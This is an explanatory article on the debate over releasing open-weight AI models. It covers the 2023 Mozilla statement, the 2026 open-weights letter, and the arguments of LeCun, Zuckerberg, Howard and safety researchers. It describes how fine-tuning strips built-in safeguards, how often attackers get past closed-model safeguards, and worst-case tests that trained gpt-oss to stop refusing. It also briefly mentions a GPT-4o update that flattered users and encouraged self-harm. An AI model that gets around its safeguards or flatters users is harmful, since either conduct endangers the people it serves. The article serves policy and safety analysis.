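# Open-source advocates' distrust of concentrated control over advanced AI

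## Open model release and the 2023 Mozilla statement

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which is safer for the most capable models. Mozilla (the organisation behind the Firefox browser), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Facebook's owner, Meta, have all defended publication. Their main worry is concentrated control, where a few companies or governments decide who may use advanced AI and how it behaves. Many AI safety researchers distrust publication because attackers can download a model as easily as anyone else and nobody can take it back. Many of these researchers also fear concentrated control, so much of the disagreement is about two factual questions: whether open release adds serious danger, and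 whether it really spreads control.

### Weights, fine-tuning and kinds of release

On 27 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its language model Kimi K3 online, along with tools for running the model efficiently. The weights are 2.8 trillion numbers that together determine what the model does, and training adjusts them until the model's output fits the training data. Developers anywhere may use, copy, modify and distribute K3, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Even at half a byte per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so in practice its users are organisations that own or rent servers.

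Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The rental platform Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb has paid Chinese developers nothing for this.

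The same freedom lets users get around safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are built into the model, and others belong to the service that runs it. A person who runs the model privately avoids the service's safeguards and can weaken the built-in ones through fine-tuning. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the cost of removing the built-in safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

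None of this is possible with a closed model unless someone steals the weights. The developer keeps them, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners'. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models mostly work this way. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, or alter the model overnight, and these powers worry advocates of openness.

K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its weights. In the stricter sense of "open-source AI", the developer also releases the code and enough information about the training data for others to rebuild the model, which they can't do with only the weights and the tools to run them. Many people ignore the distinction (the headline of Feng's article called K3 "open source"), and most of what people say about open-source AI concerns open-weight models.

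### The setting in late October 2023

President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the British government hosted world leaders at its AI Safety Summit a few days later. Mozilla published its statement the same week. Neither the order nor the summit restricted open models. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of powerful models "with widely accessible weights", and called on the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, to protect small businesses and entrepreneurs.

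The direction of the policy debate alarmed open-source advocates. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman of Mozilla and a co-author welcomed much of the order but complained that the summit had leaned on self-regulation by AI companies and had entertained licensing, which would require developers to get official permission for a large language model. They also wrote that some people were using fear of human extinction to promote rules that would shut down open-source AI. Licensing is hardest on open models because a regulator who grants a licence will want somebody to answer for how people use the model, and a developer who has given the weights away can't do that. Surman and the co-author quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought licensing would increase concentration and might make AI's risks worse.

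### What the signatories claimed

Mozilla's one-page *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that open models carry risks and that malicious people can abuse them. The signatories argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They give no evidence for either claim beyond having seen it "time and time again".

The claim about scrutiny has held up well in ordinary software, where outsiders read the code, find a bug, and the maintainers ship a fix. Surman and the co-author could point to a recent case of open source helping to catch critical bugs in tools for AI development. But the claim applies only partly to AI models. Nobody can find faults by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can by reading code, and releasing a repaired model doesn't fix the copies of the old one that people already have.

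The other claim, that closed technology can also be abused, may be true but doesn't settle much. Policymakers need to know the marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The 2023 statement doesn't mention marginal risk. A few months later, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, organised a letter in which nearly 50 signatories asked the Commerce Department to judge open models by their marginal risk compared with closed ones. They cited research from Stanford and Princeton that had found limited evidence of new risks. According to Mozilla (2024), they also wanted rules to apply mainly to uses of AI and not to restrict the sharing of models.

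In the statement's best-known line, the signatories called the idea that tight, proprietary control is the only protection against society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Because they objected to treating such control as the only protection, a reader could agree with the whole sentence and still want the developer of a particularly dangerous model to keep its weights private.

The signatories also warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind" of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. They seem to have had in mind regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Compliance costs that are minor for a large company can force a university laboratory or start-up to close. Mozilla nonetheless supported well-designed regulation, listing it with open markets and open source as one of three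 levers for governing AI, and Surman and his co-author regretted that the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law.

The signatories then asked for investment in a range of approaches "from open source to open science", with three aims:

1. a faster understanding of AI's risks and harms, through independent research and shared knowledge;
2. more public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems;
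3. lower barriers for new developers who want to build AI responsibly.

Not all of the aims depend on downloadable weights. A small developer that can't afford to train a large model from scratch needs someone else's weights, or something close to them. Independent researchers benefit greatly from having weights, though some of their work needs only generous access to a closed model. Regulators could monitor closed systems even if developers published nothing, provided the law gave them access. A government could pursue most of the second aim, and part of the first, while banning the release of the most powerful models.

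### Who signed in 2023

The published page names 82 people and gives a total of 1,821 signatures. Several of the named signatories had an obvious stake in open models. LeCun and Joelle Pineau worked at Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its own models, and Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite worked at Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models. Three people from the French model developer Mistral also signed, as did Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

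Longtime critics of large technology companies also signed the statement. They included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the industry's concentration, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI. Signatories also included the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, Corynne McSherry of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

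The signatories were a mixed group, so they could agree on openness only in general terms. They wrote that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", but agreed that "open, responsible and transparent approaches" would be critical to safety. The statement therefore did not call for every model to be released. Surman and his co-author described its purpose modestly, as a public acknowledgement that open source is neither a silver bullet nor a danger.

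### The July 2026 letter

Nearly three years later, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Meta signed a second document, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More specific events prompted this one than the 2023 statement. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) noted. Within days, reports emerged that the Trump administration might ban advanced Chinese models.

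Parts of the administration had wanted this for some time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) listed several attempts from 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House had considered letting US companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who disliked regulation blocked all of these plans. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that an interagency panel approved blacklisting those firms in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. K3 revived the idea. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, also newly accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's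 Fable model through covert, large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Microsoft led the drafting of the letter, which appeared on 24 July and does not mention China. The signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted laws against its unlawful forms.

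The signatories repeated parts of the 2023 case. They warned against leaving advanced AI "in the hands of a few providers" and argued that a small number of closed models creates single points of failure. They were blunter than the 2023 signatories about the drawback of release, conceding that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that defenders against cyberattack need models as good as the attackers'.

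But the emphasis had changed. In 2023 the signatories addressed the world about safety and accountability. The 2026 letter opens with American software pioneers and goes on to American leadership, cheaper models for business, competition among suppliers, and freedom from lock-in to one provider. It still includes scrutiny by outside researchers, but has no real counterpart to the 2023 aim of equipping regulators to monitor large systems.

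The signatories changed in the same direction. Individuals signed the 2023 statement, while organisations, nearly all of them companies, signed the 2026 letter. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are not among them, but because the letter came largely from industry, their absence is little evidence of what they think.

### Who joined later, and what they stood to gain

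The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and every model developer among them already published weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out. Google and OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, joined over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claims about security.

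Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that a company's source of income predicts its position on open models fairly well. Nvidia sells the chips that all models run on, so more models mean more customers, and open models bring in buyers other than the few giants that design their own chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Replit, a coding company that builds on other firms' models, told Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that it would welcome the pressure on prices. IANS reported that DoorDash, the food delivery company and another signatory, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

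OpenAI's position is less clear. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. But OpenAI then signed a letter against restrictions. Forlini suggested that it feared officials deciding which models a company may offer. That fear had some basis, since in June the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

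Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and a ban would have removed their cheapest competitors. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the affair a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". The letter's arguments could still be right, but its 270 corporate signatures are weak evidence for them. The unusual alliance of 2023 was stronger evidence because many of its members had no commercial interest.

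### What Washington decided

The administration has not banned American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In the week of the letter, it already distinguished open release, which it supported, from covert industrial-scale distillation, which it called theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Decoder wrote that after the outcry from Silicon Valley, officials backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October, the government had not blacklisted anyone over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

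Blacklisting might not have achieved much anyway. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the Entity List, and its weights are still public.

Two measures in Congress, both still proposals in mid-October, would restrict the government's own use of Chinese models. A bill from October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon, and would also cover models that others derive from Chinese ones. On 20 November the two House committees warned that American business was growing dependent on Chinese models, and compared the danger to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Their first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", calls for American models that companies can download and adapt. The committees want less Chinese AI in American products, but they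 assume companies will still want open weights.

The firmest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences where data centres abroad would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The rule may slow the next Chinese models, but it does not remove K3 or any existing copies of it.

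## The case against control by a few companies or governments

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that a handful of companies, whether American or Chinese, should not supply the AI that everyone else depends on. LeCun is a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found his own company. His case is broader than that of the July 2026 letter, which defended open models mainly as good for American business.

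### AI assistants as a source of information

LeCun gave a full version of the argument in a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He began by saying that many people already ask an AI assistant instead of consulting a library or a primary source. He expects the habit to spread as assistants move into smart glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears, until nearly all the information people receive comes through AI.

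Yann LeCun argued that no AI assistant can be neutral. Its developers choose the training texts and decide which answers to reward, and their choices favour some languages, values and political opinions over others. If people could choose from thousands of assistants, these biases might matter no more than those of thousands of newspapers. LeCun fears that there will be only a few assistants, all from the United States and China, and that they will reduce cultural diversity and weaken democracies around the world.

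Most countries can't escape this control by building their own large language models, because they lack the money, computing power or engineers. Some have built them, but LeCun rated those models as good rather than great, and he thinks people will use the best system available. He therefore wants an open model good enough to compete with the closed ones. Governments, companies and charities could fine-tune it for the people they serve, and the public would have a choice of assistants, much as it does of newspapers.

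A closed developer could also sell its assistant in many cultural versions, and probably would if customers paid, but it would decide which versions to allow and could withdraw one under pressure from its own government. Downloaded weights remove that power, which is the best reason to prefer them. The argument is weaker in assuming that fine-tuning can change a model's outlook deeply enough, which LeCun's own project has since tested.

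### From open weights to shared training

LeCun's early posts, from 2023, mostly defended what Meta was already doing with its Llama models. He wrote that openness was the only way for AI platforms to reflect all of human knowledge and culture, Tangermann reported in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. He imagined the public contributing to AI as it does to Wikipedia. He feared that regulators would stifle open models and leave a few American and Chinese companies in charge, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few companies*.

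By December 2024, when he addressed the UN Security Council, he wanted base models to be not only free and open but also trained jointly by data centres around the world. The record of the Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) shows that he still praised Meta, saying that people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published 85,000 models derived from it. However, those models all started from one that a single company had designed.

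LeCun later made that objection himself. He told the UN audience in 2026 that he had tried to get Meta's leaders to take a major part in shared training, but the idea "didn't quite fly". After leaving, he became chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. He wrote in its announcement of a shared training project: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." So LeCun no longer thinks that open weights are enough. Whoever trains a model still chooses its data, design and goals, and everyone else adapts the result.

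Some of the governments he has in mind seem to agree. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that the delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported the keynote's message.

### How Project Tapestry works

The AI Alliance's Tapestry project aims to let many countries train one model together while each keeps its data at home. In *Consortium Training* (2026), Dean Wampler, who works on Tapestry at IBM and the Alliance, compared the method to the way phones learn to recognise faces. A phone receives the model's weights, trains them on its owner's face and sends back only the changes. A central computer merges these with the changes from millions of other phones and sends out the improved model. Tapestry would use the same loop with a few dozen large computing sites instead of phones.

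Suppose two sites are training a model that has only two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. Each site trains on its own documents. Site A ends up with 0.70 and 0.10, and site B with 0.50 and 0.40. Both send their numbers to the centre, which averages them and returns 0.60 and 0.25 as the starting point for the next round. Both sites now have a model that reflects both collections, though neither has seen the other's documents. If site A had trained on three times as much text, the centre might count its numbers three times, giving 0.65 and 0.175. Real models have billions of weights, and merging them well takes more than a simple average.

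Documents that each partner stores locally can still leak, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. One partner could then find another's secrets in the shared weights. According to the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Wampler counted this among the project's hard problems, along with unequal hardware and the merging itself.

The first results appeared on 1 September 2026. Four sites, in India, Australia and the United States, had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The project's page, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), reports two problems. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site also had more chips and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple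 of its partner's updates. If that pattern held in a larger consortium, the best-equipped members would learn little from the others, and some of the inequality that LeCun complains about would reappear inside the project.

The most awkward finding is that further training a model on culturally specific texts changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A country that adapted the shared model this way might get an assistant that expresses local values in surveys but otherwise advises people much as before. LeCun's plan for a diverse supply of assistants depends on whether training can also change how they behave in ordinary use. One early experiment can't settle that, and other ways of training may do better.

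Tapestry is also a long way from competing with the leading companies. Its organisers plan to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. They would attempt a frontier-scale model in the summer of 2027 or later, and only if they can find the computing power, data and money. LeCun's claim that a worldwide effort could overtake the closed models is still unproven.

### The internet and the printing press

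LeCun nonetheless believes that open models will win. He told the UN audience that in the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap standard hardware running open-source software had replaced them, and mobile phone networks later made the same change. He calls the same outcome inevitable in AI because customers prefer cheaper, more secure software that they can run themselves.

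Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that the internet stayed open only because particular people made particular choices. Vint Cerf helped to develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web on which anyone could build. Large telecoms and computing firms had strong reasons to want something more closed. LeCun's own behaviour fits Konwinski's reading better, since he would have little reason to give speeches to the Security Council if openness were inevitable. Any comparison with the internet must also account for the cost of training a new frontier model, which is now billions of dollars.

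In 2024, LeCun compared AI to the printing press to illustrate how it could spread knowledge and start a new renaissance. In 2026, he used the comparison to criticize people who would restrict AI for security reasons. He likened them to someone limiting the use of the press in the 15th century and called their position "medieval obscurantism". The comparison fits AI as a source of information better than AI that carries out tasks, because a printed book can describe how to break into a computer but can't do it.

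LeCun's confidence rests on the premise that the dangers are widely overstated, which many safety researchers reject. *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026) summarises a conversation after the keynote in which he gave some reasons. He said that having the recipe for a weapon is different from building one, and that defensive uses of AI tend to keep up with offensive ones. He expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but in the Security Council speech he predicted that they would stay under human control because guardrails would shape their behaviour, much as unbreakable laws would shape ours. He didn't explain how this would work for an open model, whose users can alter the guardrails.

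### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2023 LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of overstating the dangers of AI. He also accused them of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture.

The charge had some basis. In May 2023 Altman had urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to get a licence. But he also said that the rules shouldn't hold back open-source projects and smaller companies working below that level. His testimony is equally consistent with a plan to shut out competitors and a sincere belief that the largest models are dangerous.

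Self-interest is a poor explanation for some of the other warnings. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was running an AI company that would gain from licensing. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that superhuman AI might arrive within a few years and that nobody could guarantee control over it. He presented action as a way to protect democracy and human rights, which LeCun also wants to protect.

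LeCun made a different complaint against Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, telling them that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to the lobbyists. Even an honest warning could do that, and legislators should watch for it when they write rules, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is correct. LeCun also worked at Meta, which stood to gain if governments did not restrict open models, although The Decoder thought his views were his own and that he may have started the company's open-source strategy himself.

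The accused have since adopted some of the critics' language. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei attacked what he called "doomerism", a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks, while still insisting that the risks are serious. Altman has publicly said he fears that too few people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*). Neither statement is much evidence of motives in 2023, but people on both sides now express a fear of concentrated control.

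### Restricting uses or restricting models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an argument that doesn't depend on LeCun's premise. In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he supposed that AI might become extremely powerful and asked who would hold that power under a licensing system. The companies that built the models would keep full access, and governments could probably obtain it too. Everyone else would get a limited version, or nothing, and would have no comparable tools for defending themselves. This imbalance would grow as AI became more powerful, and Howard argued that it could lead to a different catastrophe from the one the restrictions were meant to prevent.

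Howard's argument is harder to dismiss than LeCun's because it gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous. Its weak point is the assumption that wide access helps people defend themselves more than it helps others attack them. If one person with a powerful model can do damage that millions of others with the same model can't prevent, sharing it would make everyone less safe, even if restricting access is unfair.

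Critics of licensing usually want the law to regulate how people use AI. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, took this position before Congress in June 2023. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that legislators regulate particular applications of software rather than software in general, and that rules for AI should likewise concentrate on the sectors and uses where the risks are greatest. Under such rules, a hospital that used an AI model for diagnosis would have to show that the system was safe, but a student could publish a small model without anyone's permission.

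At the same hearing, Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, gave the main objection to Delangue's approach of regulating uses. He said nobody may know enough in advance to list the dangerous uses of large general-purpose models, so he favoured testing models before their developers trained or deployed them. He suggested that the government require this through its contracts with computing suppliers. Rules about uses suit hospitals, banks and employers, which have to obey the law and can be sued, but they offer much less protection against criminals, who can download a model to write malware and won't report to a regulator.

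### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his early case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Fortune (2025) quoted his hope that openness would ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also argued that closing American models to keep them from China would mostly hurt the United States and its allies, because spies could easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive (reproduced in Hasnain, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*). He admitted to a business motive as well. Apple's control of its platform had constrained Meta's products, and he didn't want a rival to have the same hold over Meta's AI (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing...*).

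In August 2026 Zuckerberg extended the argument to superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. People's values conflict, he wrote, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others and could never be benevolent to everyone. He would rather have safety come from a balance of power, in which many people and businesses use agents that serve their own goals and keep one another in check. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody did, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side can often afford much better representation. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

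A courtroom is a favourable example because both sides get a hearing and a judge enforces the rules. A computer network has no judge, and an attacker may need only one flaw while the defender has to fix them all. To address some of this, Zuckerberg wants defenders such as the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than attackers, and in some cases better models. On biological weapons, he admits that there is little precedent, and he proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but that may be too late if the first case is severe.

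The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, even though people may lose control of the systems altogether. Zuckerberg does discuss that possibility, writing that a system that improved itself might become so efficient that it commanded more intelligence than everyone else combined, even with a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. He therefore relies on a few very large companies to maintain a balance of power in the case where it would matter most.

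The essay also promises people access to superintelligence more than control over it. Most people would get theirs as a personal agent from Meta, free or at a low price, and Zuckerberg commits only to releasing "some" open models. He offers protections against Meta, including a private mode and a board that can approve the safety criteria for new models, but users of the agent would have no weights to keep or modify. By LeCun's standards, someone who relies on Meta's agent for information is in the same position as someone who relies on OpenAI's.

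### Where the advocates disagree

Zuckerberg and LeCun also disagree about how power should be distributed among countries. LeCun wants the rest of the world to stop depending on the United States and China. Zuckerberg's argument for a balance of power applies mainly to individuals and institutions, and he wants American models to lead. He supports export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories, but opposes restricting access to foreign open models.

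Konwinski is closest to the safety researchers in his view of the dangers. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why someone would want to centralise access. But he objects that private companies would then be making decisions that don't belong to them. He cites an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski complained that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Zuckerberg's position is between Konwinski's and LeCun's. He takes the specific risks seriously enough to propose measures against them, but said in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* that centralisation worried him more than any of those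 risks.

Konwinski also does not think AI should be open whatever the consequences. He wants a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists from many institutions could work on the most advanced models without joining a private laboratory. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke after LeCun at the Security Council in 2024, shared his worry that a few corporations and countries dominate AI. She proposed public investment in computing and data, and an international research institute.

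## Why many safety researchers distrust open release

A developer who finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can repair the model or withdraw it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

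### Releases that nobody can undo

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the core argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall them, stop users from removing the safeguards, or see who is running the model and why. Users can also train new harmful abilities into the model, so tests before release are weak evidence of how modified copies will behave. If the developer later publishes a safer version, the people most likely to cause harm have the least reason to switch to it.

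Seger and her colleagues accepted that open source had done far more good than harm in ordinary software, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, "at least initially", until society had better defences.

In a sarcastic social media post in autumn 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, to make them safer. The comparison leaves out the many harmless uses of a language model, which are the main reason the question of open release is hard.

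Bengio's recent work is closer to Seger's position than to Hinton's joke. He and Seger co-wrote a 2026 paper with Casper and other colleagues, including a researcher at Hugging Face. They count wider research and the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights, and they ask for better safeguards rather than an end to open release. But they don't expect any safeguard to survive enough fine-tuning, so developers can at best make tampering difficult.

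Some developers of open models accept the argument too. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, publishes the weights of its GLM models. Z.ai staff and the safety organisation Concordia AI point out in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back. They add, in favour of release, that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced attackers are the main concern, not lone amateurs.

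The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Still, the developer of a closed model can notice such attacks, ban the account and improve the safeguard.

### How the comparison changes the marginal risk

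Releasing a dangerous model adds little danger if attackers already have an equally capable one, so both sides talk about the marginal risk of a release. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it is difficult to agree on what to compare the model with.

How much hacking ability the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro added depends on which model it is compared with. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, almost 48 percentage points more than its predecessor, K3, which solved 33.3%. But DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so K3.1 Pro added nothing compared with that model. Moonshot preferred to compare K3.1 Pro with closed models, which it said were still ahead,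 but that comparison is fair only if attackers can get around the closed models' safeguards.

An attacker will choose the best tool available, so the DeepSeek comparison seems the most sensible for judging this one release, but it becomes misleading over a series of releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher on hacking than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet together they have raised the best score available to the public by 30 points.

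According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore asked before releasing gpt-oss whether attackers could train the model to a dangerous level, and whether the model went significantly beyond other open models in biology.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Developers had usually tested how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests. Those tests don't measure how dangerous the model could become if attackers can change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build such a model from scratch.

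The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, after which it complied with nearly all of them and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking, and compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

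In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training in hacking made little difference. The model scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools rather than a lack of security knowledge.

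Wallace and colleagues reasonably concluded from their results that the release added only a small risk. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so those models may have been more dangerous than they looked, and gpt-oss's marginal risk even smaller. But a determined attacker might have found better methods or training data. The conclusion also applies only to one model in August 2025. The researchers warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the "High" level.

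### Removing dangerous material from training data

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models on text after removing material on biology that could help with weapons. The filtered models scored low on tests related to biological threats but did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training designed to restore the knowledge.

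That is much better than teaching a finished model to forget, which other researchers have reversed with fewer than 100 training examples. But filtering also removed many harmless documents, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a web search.

OpenAI had less success. It filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several collections of biology text. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving. The two models were about equally good at both general tasks and biology. One likely reason is that half of a large biology collection is still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues think that the results depend heavily on how developers filter, but that developers publish too little detail for anyone to be sure.

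Hacking is harder to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws had grown as a by-product of broader training, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot removed security material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. It then gave the model three attempts to write a working attack on each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

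Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which few developers have done. But the result is discouraging, because the filter lowered the model's score by only 9.5 points, and the rest of its training had raised it by far more. Filtering looks promising for specialised knowledge such as virology, but much less so for skills that a good programmer has anyway.

### What criminals were doing in 2026

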